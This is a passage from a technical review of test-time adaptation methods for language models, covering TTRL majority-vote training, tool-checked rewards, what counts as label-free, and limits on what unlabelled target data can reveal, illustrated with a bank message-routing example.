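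Later methods differ mainly in what the system learns from before it answers. SyTTA, from Xu, Yao and colleagues, keeps TLM's offline order. Xu, Chen and Yin instead learn from one prompt at a time, then reset the model. CTTA-T, from Liu and colleagues, passes once through a stream in which the domain keeps changing. TTARAG, from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, adds passages from an outside collection. TF-TTCL, from Zheng and colleagues, writes rules without changing the model's weights.

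| Method | Target inputs already learned from when it answers a query | What carries over to the next query | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLM, offline | the whole test set, including the query | weights | none |
| TLM, online | earlier questions | weights | none |
| SyTTA | the whole batch of questions, including the query | weights, until the domain changes | the base model's predictions, for reference |
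| Single-prompt updates | the query | nothing | a controller trained on labelled examples |
| CTTA-T | earlier questions | weights and a statistical summary of past inputs | the original weights |
| TTARAG | the query, with retrieved passages | nothing | a searchable text collection |
| TF-TTCL | earlier questions | written rules | output probabilities |

### Adding the answer's first words

SyTTA is meant for a service that collects a batch of questions from one domain, adapts the model to them in a single pass, freezes the weights and then answers the same questions. Xu, Yao and colleagues call this protocol transductive, meaning that the method learns from the inputs it will be scored on. They reset the model before it moves to another domain.

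Its two main loss terms are the perplexity objective from TLM and the entropy of the model's predictions at each of the first four tokens it generates in answer to a question. A third term penalises predictions that move far from the base model's, to prevent the collapse that occurred with Tent. The procedure also rebalances the first two terms during adaptation, because the entropy term can be large enough to dominate the perplexity term. Using four tokens worked better on average than using sixteen. The model is most uncertain at the start of its answer, and later positions seem to add mostly noise.

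The addition helped modestly on the specialised domains. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average ROUGE score was 16.5 without adaptation, 25.0 with TLM and between 25.1 and 26.4 with four-token SyTTA, depending on the variant. It helped more on general instructions, where the averages were 31.0, 33.2 and 37.3, in the same order. The headline gain of "over 120%" with only four extra tokens doesn't match the paper's results. Four tokens at best roughly doubled the score of Qwen2.5-7B on agriculture, and the gain above 120% required sixteen tokens.

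Xu, Yao and colleagues also reran the older methods. TLM lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on Dolly, a set of general instructions, from 30.7 to 24.8, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a small rise for the same model and dataset. Tent collapsed in most of the tests but doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on agriculture to 19.6, well above TLM's 11.2. The ranking of label-free methods appears to depend heavily on the model and set-up, and a bank without labels would have no direct way to tell which method worked best in its own case.

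### One prompt at a time

Adapting to a whole batch assumes that its questions are related. Xu, Chen and Yin think this is often false in real traffic, where a request for a poem may follow one about tax. In their setting, the model takes a few gradient steps on a prompt, answers it and discards the update. An earlier method called SLOT does the same. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a similar method for agents that operate websites, which updates only a single added vector that starts each episode at zero. If a page labels its search button "Go", training on the page's text makes the model more likely to click "Go" and less likely to look for a button called "Search".

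A single prompt gives a model very little to learn from. Xu, Chen and Yin tested plain updates with a fixed learning rate (the size of each step) on Llama-3.3-70B. They measured the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, where lower is better. This average went from 2.21 to 2.19 after one step, then rose to 5.85 after two and 11.59 after four. The generated answers became worthless, with ROUGE falling from 23.3 to 0.3 after five steps. The same updates barely changed Qwen3-32B's results.

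The remedy is a small controller network that reads a summary of the prompt and sets a separate learning rate for each layer at each step. With it, one step lowered Llama's 2.21 to 1.66. The generated text improved less reliably, with ROUGE falling to 22.4 after one step and reaching 27.3 after five. Gains were steadiest on news summaries and on questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt contains most of the answer. On open questions with no passage, a smaller Llama model did worse with the controller than without any adaptation.

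Xu, Chen and Yin call the method unsupervised because the controller receives no correct answers during use. But they trained the controller using the correct answers to roughly 30,000 prompts for each combination of dataset and model. The bank, which has 32 filed messages, would need thousands more before it could adapt without labels. This requirement is more demanding than anything in Tent's definition, and the phrase "no labels at test time" leaves it out. Xu, Chen and Yin suggest that a controller trained on a larger body of text might transfer to new domains, which would bring the method closer to what most readers understand by label-free.

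### A stream whose domain keeps changing

CTTA-T follows a stricter order, in which the model sees each question once, predicts an answer, and updates immediately, without access to source data or to past or future questions. The system keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, which are treated as correct answers (pseudo-labels). The system then mixes part of the student's weights into the teacher's, using a larger share when the new questions differ from earlier ones. To measure that difference, it keeps a running summary of how the features of past inputs vary together, so the ban on past data covers only the questions themselves, not statistics about them.

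Liu and colleagues tested CTTA-T on sequences of seven or eleven tasks, in several orders. Without adaptation, the model's answers exactly matched the reference 54.2% of the time on average. CTTA-T raised this to 55.9%. Every other method they tried did worse than no adaptation, with Tent at 26.8%. Task order also mattered, as Tent averaged 36.0% on the eleven tasks in one order and 8.3% in another.

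After each update, CTTA-T randomly resets some of the teacher's weights to their original values, which limits how far the teacher drifts. The full method beat the unadapted model by less than two percentage points, but without the resets its average was 47.6%, well below the unadapted model's. So in a long stream with changing domains, most of the benefit came from limiting drift.

TF-TTCL also answers each question on arrival, but it stores what it learns as text. The model attempts each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as better than the rest. If every answer is different, it writes no rule. Otherwise, it takes the most confident attempt that gave the most common answer and the most confident attempt that gave a different one, then prompts the same model to explain what separates them. For a problem in which Henry and three friends share some pizzas,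 the resulting rules are to count everyone who gets a share and to avoid dividing by three.

Zheng and colleagues insist on this order because they consider it closer to real use, and they criticise methods that go over the test questions before answering them. Their comparison of settings marks TLM as online, but only its secondary experiments are. TF-TTCL counts as adaptation under the wording that allows changes to a model's inputs, but not under the formal definition of Hu and colleagues, which minimises a loss over parameters.

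### Why training on retrieved text got a different name

Hardt and Sun (2024) proposed searching a large index of text for the passages most similar to the current input and briefly fine-tuning the model on them before it answers. This method needs no target labels and happens at test time, but Hu and colleagues call it test-time training and exclude it from their setting. They object that it assumes access during deployment to the training data or some other store of knowledge, which users often lack, and that searching takes extra time.

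Both objections are about access and resources rather than labels. The first is strong if the only suitable text is the model's private training data, but weaker if public text also works, as TTARAG suggests. For each query, TTARAG resets the model, retrieves passages and splits each in two, usually at the first punctuation mark. A passage for the bank might read "A standing order is a fixed regular payment, which the customer can cancel at any time." The model trains to predict the second part from the query and the first part. After training on three such predictions, it answers the query with the retrieved passages in its prompt.

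Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the adapted model with an unchanged model given the same passages, so the benefit doesn't come only from having the passages to read. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of biomedical questions rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. On a broader benchmark covering finance, sport, music, film and general questions, it rose only from 29.8% to 31.9%, about the same as when the unchanged model was asked to reason step by step (31.6%). The average time per question on the broader benchmark rose from 0.36 to 2.45 seconds, compared with 4.32 seconds for step-by-step reasoning.

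Sun, Chen and colleagues call this test-time adaptation, although it needs the kind of text collection that Hu and colleagues gave as their reason for exclusion. Hu and colleagues also use the name "test-time training" confusingly. In their main comparison it refers to Hardt and Sun's retrieval method, but their appendix lists the original test-time training of 2020 as a foundational example of test-time adaptation. The 2020 method required a special task during source training and no retrieval, whereas Hardt and Sun's method requires retrieval and can start from a finished model.

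Other papers classify the same work differently. Zheng and colleagues list Hardt and Sun's work under test-time training in their table but under test-time adaptation in their text. Liu and colleagues classify it as domain adaptation. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) uses test-time training as the general term for adapting a language model with signals from its test inputs, and lists TLM as an example, although Hu and colleagues had defined TLM's setting in contrast to test-time training.

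## Does training on the model's own majority answer count as label-free?

TF-TTCL uses a majority vote among the model's answers to write its rules, and the same kind of vote can also train the model's weights. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each of the model's answers and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called a reward, normally depends on whether the answer matches the correct one, but test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) compares it with the majority answer instead.

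Researchers usually describe training on the model's own majority answer as label-free because nobody labels the data. But the training is the same as training on labels, except that the majority answer replaces the label. Some later versions also check the majority answer with outside tools.

### From a vote to an update

TTRL handles each test question as follows.

1. The model writes 64 attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
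2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The procedure keeps 32 of the attempts and updates the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely.

The update compares each attempt with the others for the same question. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

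$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If 24 of the 32 attempts match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The matching attempts get a weight of +0.58 and the others −1.73, so the update pushes the model towards the majority answer and away from the rest. If all 32 match, every weight is zero and the question has no effect. The next pass takes a new vote from the updated model's answers, so the pseudo-label can change.

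### A large gain, and the access behind it

The main result of Zuo and colleagues is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition. Accuracy, averaged over 16 sampled answers to each problem, rose from 12.9% before TTRL to 40.2% after it, or from about four problems to twelve. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

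Zuo and colleagues trained the model without correct answers, but on the same questions they later used to score it. They trained on each benchmark separately, with 80 passes over the AIME questions and 10 over MATH-500. They call this test-time training and reserve "test-time adaptation" for a future version that learns from a stream. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, use "test-time adaptation" for Zuo and colleagues' existing method. They also object that repeated training on a fixed set of questions may fit the model to the questions' wording, so they have the model reword each question and vote across the versions. This raised Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks to 61.5%, compared with 54.0% for TTRL and 31.7% without adaptation.

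The gain doesn't seem to depend much on having seen the test questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 30 AIME problems. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 32.7% to 65.5%, most of the way to the 73.0% it reached when trained on MATH-500 itself.

The model probably learned, in part, to finish its answers. Zuo and colleagues report that before training, the same small model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of those problems in an average of 624 tokens. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model also scores 83.6% on MATH-500 without test-time training. Learning to finish answers can't be the whole explanation,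 though, because the instruction-tuned version scores only 16.7% on AIME, against 43.3% for TTRL in the same comparison.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the bank runs TTRL on its customers' messages, including "I want to cancel my order", which belongs under payments there. The retailers' model chooses payments in 35% of its attempts, cancellations in 45%, and other headings in 20%. The vote will probably select cancellations. Suppose an update then doubles the weight of that answer and rescales the probabilities to add up to one:

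$$\frac{2\times0.45}{2\times0.45+0.35+0.20}=\frac{0.90}{1.45}\approx0.62.$$

The wrong answer rises from 45% to 62%, and the right one falls to $0.35/1.45$, or 24%. After three such updates, they are at 87% and 8%. If the 45% answer had been correct, the same updates would have made the model more likely to give the right answer.

The calculation applies a formula that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A real gradient step moves the model only part of the way towards the value the formula gives. But they prove that the majority answer's probability approaches one if that answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had.

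The formula treats each question in isolation, but in practice questions share the model's weights. He et al. tested both situations with a related reward based on the model's confidence instead of a vote. When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. They then trained it separately on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong. In each case, two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. Training on wrong answers can therefore improve a model on other problems, which may be why training on 30 AIME problems helped so much with MATH-500.

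Zuo and colleagues give another reason why false majorities do less harm than one might expect. Early in training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched what true labels would have produced. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so most of them differed from the pseudo-label and correctly received zero. If the vote selects a wrong answer given in 17% of attempts, and the right answer appears in 5%, the other 78% still get the correct reward, compared with only 20% in the bank example.

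The high figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it mostly reflects wrong attempts that the procedure correctly declined to reward. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, every positive reward still goes to a wrong answer.

### How often the vote is false

False majorities become more common as questions get harder. The table gives Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in percent. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems that falls between the other two sets in difficulty.

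| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, one answer | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| No adaptation, vote of 16 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 19.2 |
| After TTRL, one answer | 73.0 | 48.9 | 15.8 |
| After tool-checked TTRL, one answer | 74.6 | 50.9 | 20.8 |

The second row implies that the majority was wrong on about 35% of the MATH-500 questions, 51% of AMC and 81% of AIME. Voting without any training did slightly better than TTRL on the two harder sets. But voting has to be repeated for every question, and it used about 37 times as many tokens per question as a single answer.

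By contrast, Zuo and colleagues report that the same model, after training, beat the original model's 16-way vote on AMC by more than 20 points. The two teams may have sampled answers differently. Either way, the claim that TTRL surpasses the vote it learns from is uncertain for this model.

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, grouped answers by how often the model gave them. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between were unpredictable. The standard update makes this worse. If a share $p$ of attempts agrees with the pseudo-label, the weight formula gives each of them

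$$A=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

With normalised rewards, an attempt in a 90% majority gets a weight of 0.33, while one whose answer wins with 20% of the vote gets 2. This weighting is sensible when the rewards come from true labels, because a rare success is informative. When they come from majority votes, it gives the most weight per attempt to the least certain pseudo-labels. Removing the normalisation raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's AIME accuracy from 15.8% to 20.6%.

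Other researchers change the vote itself. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of attempts to one majority answer discards information the other attempts might contain, including correct minority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when it meets strict criteria, and adding negative labels to rule out some answers. These methods need no outside information, but they cannot recognise when a strong majority is wrong.

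### Losing answers the model once had

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse on some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training, for three models and two benchmarks, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably before training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before, and got worse on 21.6%.

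The "extinction window" is the early period in which a correct answer still competes with a wrong one. Lin and colleagues examined the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up failing or doing worse on. The correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first but almost never by the last third of training, and the model rarely recovered a problem after that.

Because they selected those problems by final outcome, some decline was bound to appear. The size of the damage is also uncertain. They classify 53.8% of this model's MATH-500 problems as degraded, with an average loss of 63 percentage points, and only 0.2% as learned. Losses on that scale should have sharply lowered the overall score, but it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the two measurements can't both describe accuracy in the same way.

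The damage seems to depend on the model. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems, presumably because its majority answers were mostly right before training.

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning sign that needs no labels. It measures how often a question's majority answer changes between training steps, and it peaks while no answer dominates and falls once one does. Their method reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on questions where a contested answer has since become dominant. It raised the average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. They say it works best when a model starts with 30–70% accuracy, because models that are nearly always right or wrong barely go through an unstable period.

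### Why more votes don't help

An obvious response to an unreliable vote is to sample more answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain when this works. A vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky, or because the model really does favour a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ sampled votes disagree with the model's true preference is at most

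$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

More samples make the majority vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%. A larger sample then makes the pseudo-label more likely to be wrong. The correct answer wins about 28% of votes with 33 samples, 21% with 65, and fewer than one in a thousand with 1,001.

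Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a false preference generally can't be identified without outside supervision, which is one instance of a wider limit on unlabelled data. The share of attempts that agree doesn't reveal it. When they adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to AIME 2025, hardly any pseudo-labels were correct, yet agreement rose until nearly every attempt gave the same answer, and accuracy fell to zero.

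When TTRL was run on five models and six benchmarks, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases, fell in four and collapsed in three. These results are for the model at the end of a fixed schedule, not at its best point, because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

He et al. found a similar problem in longer training. On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on the majority answer at first worked about as well as training on true labels. Accuracy then fell while agreement continued to rise, and even their most stable settings failed after around 1,000 steps. They consider small test sets safer because the changes to the model stay more local, but the AIME 2025 collapse happened on only 30 questions, so training on a small set can also collapse.

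### Checking answers with a tool

Liao and colleagues add an outside check to TTRL that can separate a correct answer from a popular one. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and an attempt, then writes a short Python program to work out the answer. The attempt passes if its answer matches the program's output. Each attempt that passes counts for several votes, five in the best setting, and the rest count for one each. Training then proceeds as before.

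Suppose that 35 of 100 attempts at a problem give the right answer, 45 share a wrong one, and 20 are scattered. The wrong answer wins an unweighted vote by 45 to 35. Now suppose each attempt that passes the check counts as five votes. If 15 of the right attempts and 5 of the 45 wrong ones pass, the right answer wins by $20+15\times5=95$ votes to $40+5\times5=65$. If 15 of the wrong ones pass instead of 5, the wrong answer wins by 105 to 95.

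Real checks were noisy enough to matter. The verifier correctly judged 73.2% of attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 39.4% of the attempts it passed were correct. It passed about half of all correct attempts. These figures imply that about 21% of all attempts were correct, so a pass nearly doubled the chance that an answer was right. A pass is therefore useful evidence, though far weaker than a label. Giving passed attempts extra votes worked better than counting only those attempts.

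The tool-checked version beat TTRL in all 15 of the main comparisons, often by only two or three points. Some of the benefit came from the second model. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% with a separate coding model as verifier and 16.7% when it verified its own answers, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. A verifier with half a billion parameters lowered a small model's average from 15.7% to 14.3%. It sometimes copied the answer it was supposed to check into a program that only printed it.

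A more dependable check had a much larger effect. Liao and colleagues also used logic puzzles about two characters, each either a knight who always tells the truth or a knave who always lies. The verifier translated each puzzle into formal constraints, which a solver program then tested. Accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% with the checks.

### Is a check a form of label?

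There is a good case for calling plain majority voting "label-free", because anyone with the model and the questions can compute the pseudo-label without any information about the correct answer. The pseudo-label looks like a label in the training formula, but the procedure still has no access to true labels. In the bank example, majority voting rewarded "cancellations", which training on true labels would not have done. The term doesn't describe access to target inputs, so users should also know that TTRL usually processes every question many times before it is scored.

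Researchers disagree more about whether a method that uses outside checks counts as label-free. Liao and colleagues say their reward "remains label-free". He and colleagues go further and count compilers, proof checkers and simulators as unsupervised sources of reward, because these tools don't rely on human effort during training. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, call part of their own method "entirely label-free" to distinguish it from methods that need external verification. Wang, Wang and colleagues define their setting as having neither correct answers nor an external verifier.

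The argument against the broad usage is that a check can reveal as much as a label. The bank has five headings, so a perfect checker that rejects four of them has identified the fifth. The same elimination works for a two-character puzzle, which has only four possible answers. Liao and colleagues instruct their verifier to prefer recomputing the answer from the question, and when that succeeds, the tool has produced the correct answer itself.

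On the other hand, a calculator or solver works only from the question. If the model did the same arithmetic correctly itself, nobody would say it had used a label. A proof checker can also accept many different proofs of one theorem, so there may be no single label for it to reveal.

It seems most useful to ask where the information about correctness came from. If a program derives it from the question alone, the method uses no target labels, but its access assumptions should include that outside tool and any second model. If the check uses an answer key, or hidden tests written by someone who knew the right result, label information has entered through the checker. Whether anyone labelled data for the training is a poor guide, because people may already have written the answers, as with the questions and answers collected from the web that He and colleagues include in their unsupervised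 category.

The bank would have trouble finding a check of the first kind. Whether "I want to cancel my order" belongs under payments depends on how the bank files its messages, which a program can't determine from the message alone. It could check the category against the bank's written filing rules, if there are any, or against a clerk's decisions, but those decisions would be labels.

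## What can unlabelled target data not reveal?

A short argument shows that unlabelled messages can't make up for not knowing how a bank files them, however many there are and whatever loss is used.

### Two banks with identical messages

Suppose two banks buy the same model to route customer messages to their teams, and receive identical messages in the same order. A fifth of the messages describe a payment as "pending". Bank A sends all of these to its card team, and Bank B sends them to its transfers team. Both banks give the adaptation procedure only the messages.

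The procedure starts from the same model and sees the same data at both banks, so it makes the same updates and gives the same answers. (If it uses random numbers, it gives the same answers with the same probabilities.) Say it sends a share $s$ of the pending messages to the card team. Its accuracy on them is $s$ at Bank A and at most $1-s$ at Bank B, so the average is at most

$$\frac{s+(1-s)}{2}=50\%.$$

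If it handles the other messages with 95% accuracy, its overall average is at most $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.95=86\%$. It can do better at one bank only by doing worse at the other:

| Pending messages sent to the card team | Accuracy at Bank A | Accuracy at Bank B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| half | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| none | 76% | 96% | 86% |

More messages would not help, because they would be the same at both banks. Entropy, perplexity and majority votes would not help either, because the procedure computes them from the model and those same messages.

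Unlabelled target data also may not reveal whether to adapt at all. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) constructs two targets with identical inputs. Adaptation lowers the model's error from 56.25% to 25% on one target but raises it from 21% to 52.75% on the other. If both targets are equally likely, any rule based only on the inputs picks the worse model half the time, which adds at least 15.6 percentage points of error on average compared with always picking the better model.

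Unlabelled inputs can't show how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which every source label is 0 and two possible targets have the same inputs. In one target the labels are all 0, so the relation has not changed, and in the other they are all 1, so it has changed completely. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

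Real banks would never receive identical messages, and Jhawar and Wang also cover the case where the messages are nearly identical. If the probability of every event the procedure can observe differs by at most 0.1 between the two banks, the procedure still picks the wrong action at least 45% of the time. Small differences add up over 2,000 messages, so a program might well be able to tell the banks apart, but it would still need to know which one uses the card team.

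### What 32 labels add

Now suppose each bank files 32 randomly chosen messages by hand. On average, about six of them will concern a pending payment, and the chance that none will is $0.8^{32}\approx0.0008$. Since each bank follows a fixed practice, the label on one such message is enough to tell the two cases apart. A procedure that then routed every pending message correctly would reach 96% at both banks. A particular method might still fail to learn the practice from six examples, even though they contain the necessary information.

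A small random sample is less useful for rare messages. If pending payments made up 1% of the traffic, a sample of 32 messages would miss them all with probability $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. Unlabelled data can help by showing which messages are worth labelling. Ariq and colleagues point out that, to compare an adapted model with the original, a bank needs labels only where the two disagree. In a simulation where the models disagreed on 1% of inputs, choosing inputs to label from that 1% reduced the average uncertainty about the correct answers there from ±0.58 to ±0.03. That took 2,000 labels and a search through about 200,000 unlabelled inputs.

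Labelling only the messages on which the two models disagree misses the errors they share. If both models wrongly send messages about pending payments to the card team, the bank will never select any of those messages for labelling. It will find out which model is better, but not that both are wrong about a fifth of its messages.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

The two banks give different answers to the same message, so at least one of them must answer it differently from the source. Covariate shift excludes this case by assuming that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption alone does not guarantee that label-free adaptation is safe.

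One of their examples places the source inputs at odd-numbered points along a line, all with the label 0, and the target inputs at the even-numbered points between them. No input occurs in both domains, so the covariate-shift condition holds whatever the target labels are. They could be all 0 or all 1, and a learner that sees only source labels and target inputs can't tell which. Similarly, the bank's customers write about overdrafts and the retailers' customers never did, so assuming that every message keeps its old heading doesn't determine the heading for a message about overdrafts.

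Earlier work had shown that adaptation can succeed if the source and target inputs are similar and a single classifier of the kind being trained does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition. If either is dropped, then for any learner and any finite amount of data, there is a target that satisfies covariate shift and the other condition, but on which the learner has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more. Their learner also has labelled source data, which fully test-time adaptation does not allow.

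They also show how the textbook correction for covariate shift, reweighting the source examples, can backfire. Take inputs between 0 and 1, spread evenly in the source. The source label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The classifier has a single cut-off, below which it answers 1 and above which it answers 0. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, with 10% error. Now let all the target inputs lie above 0.9:

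- If their labels are still 1, the ordinary classifier gets every one wrong, and with enough data reweighting brings the error close to zero.
- If their labels have changed to 0, the ordinary classifier gets every one right, and reweighting brings the error close to 100%.

The source data and the target inputs are the same in both cases.

These worst-case results prove that a bad target exists for every method, not that a bank is likely to encounter one. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where unlabelled target data provably reduce the number of source labels a learner needs. But they find that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data may have to grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

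### Estimating how common an answer is

Under label shift, unlabelled data can show what share of the bank's messages are complaints, even though this seems to require labels. Suppose a classifier flags 34% of those messages as complaints. On the retailers' messages, it flagged 90% of the real complaints (its true-positive rate) and 20% of everything else (its false-positive rate).

Because complaints and other messages each read as they did before, and the classifier's output depends only on the text, both rates carry over to the bank. If $\pi$ is the true share of complaints, then

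$$0.34=0.90\,\pi+0.20\,(1-\pi)=0.20+0.70\,\pi,$$

which gives $\pi=0.14/0.70=0.20$. A fifth of the bank's messages are complaints, although nobody has filed any of them.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that the general version converges on the right answer as the data grow. (They learned afterwards that epidemiologists had a similar estimator in 1966.) With more than two classes, there is one equation for each predicted class $\hat y$:

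$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y),$$

where $p$ refers to the source and $q$ to the target. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the equations must have a single solution. For two classes, this means that the true-positive and false-positive rates must differ. A weak classifier also magnifies errors. With rates of 50% and 40%, the last step would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.70, so a one-point error in the flagged share would shift the estimate by ten points.

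The two error rates must come from labelled source data. The bank can't estimate them from its 2,000 unfiled messages, so the method doesn't count as fully test-time adaptation unless the software company provides the rates with the model.

The bank can use the estimate to correct individual predictions. Suppose half of the retailers' messages were complaints, and the model gives one bank message a 60% chance of being one, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Complaints are now 0.4 times as common as before and other messages 1.6 times as common, so the odds become $1.5\times0.4/1.6=0.375$, a probability of 27%. If the model's original probabilities were accurate, the message is probably not a complaint.

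All this assumes that the shift is label shift. Suppose half of the bank's messages are complaints, but customers phrase them in new ways and the classifier catches only 48% of them. It would then flag $0.5\times0.48+0.5\times0.20=34\%$ of messages, as before, and the estimate of 20% would be far too low. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the source messages to the estimated proportions and seeing whether they resemble the target messages. This might reveal the new phrasing, but it could not reveal a change in routing practice that left the messages themselves unchanged.

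Sometimes the target data contain enough information to identify the right correction, but a method discards it. Jhawar and Wang consider scores centred on +2 for positive items and −2 for negative ones, in equal numbers, with a cut-off at 0. The average score in the target then rises to 1. If every score has risen by 1, the cut-off should also rise by 1. But the average would also be 1 if the scores within each class were unchanged and positive items now made up 75% of the total. The cut-off should then fall, to about −0.27 if the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1. A method that uses only the average can't distinguish these two cases, though the full distribution of scores might.

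The researchers found a similar loss of information on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs. Changing only the order of the images changed which of five adaptation choices worked best in 157 of 270 comparisons. A selector that ignored order could not respond to these changes, while one that tracked changes along the stream came within 0.31 percentage points of the best choice on average in the controlled tests. The tracking selector lost its advantage when the researchers randomised the streams.

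### When lower entropy means fewer errors

Covariate shift doesn't guarantee that entropy minimisation, the objective Tent uses, will help. It needs a link between confidence and correctness as well. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, give a general version of the gradient condition that test-time training and TLM also needed. If $\psi$ is the label-free loss and $\ell$ the true one, they assume that, for weights near the original ones,

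$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ \ge\ \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta,$$

with $\alpha>0$ and an allowance $\zeta\ge0$ for imperfections. Once the model is nearly as good as it can be, the right-hand side may be negative, and the two gradients no longer have to agree. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) has a toy case of this danger, in which minimising entropy moves an already optimal classifier to trivial predictions.

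The condition can't hold for the pending messages at both banks at once. If the model chooses only between the two teams, the true gradients for the two banks point in opposite directions, so a step that helps one bank harms the other.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that entropy minimisation works in one setting, where a misleading feature is correlated with the label in the source but unrelated to it in the target. For example, retailers' customers might use exclamation marks mainly in complaints, while the bank's customers use them everywhere. This isn't pure covariate shift, because exclamation marks are evidence about the label only in the source, but the proof shows what the method relies on.

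Let $t$ be the model's score for a message, where the sign gives the answer and the size gives the confidence. Chen and colleagues approximate entropy by the loss $e^{-|t|}$. Suppose the exclamation marks raise or lower $t$ by 1 with equal probability. For a confident message with a score of 3, the average loss is then $(e^{-2}+e^{-4})/2=0.077$, compared with 0.050 without the exclamation marks, so the model can lower entropy by ignoring them. For an undecided message with a score of 0, the exclamation marks reduce the loss from 1 to 0.37, so the model can lower entropy by relying on them.

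The confident messages must therefore outweigh the others. Chen and colleagues' proof requires a starting model that is already fairly accurate on the target and doesn't depend too heavily on the misleading feature. The target classes must also be well separated, without abrupt gaps between confident and undecided items. Entropy minimisation is plausible under covariate shift in similar conditions, when the model starts out mostly right and the target inputs fall into groups that match the answers. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds that if the shift merges those groups, the method treats them as one and can end up giving every item the same answer.

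Adaptation must also stop before further updates reduce accuracy. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, adapted an image classifier after removing every image it had initially classified correctly. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images, so the method does not need initially correct answers on the images it learns from. How the network represented the images mattered more. Early updates gathered target images into tighter groups close to the training images of each class. Later updates kept tightening the groups but moved them away from the training images, and accuracy fell.

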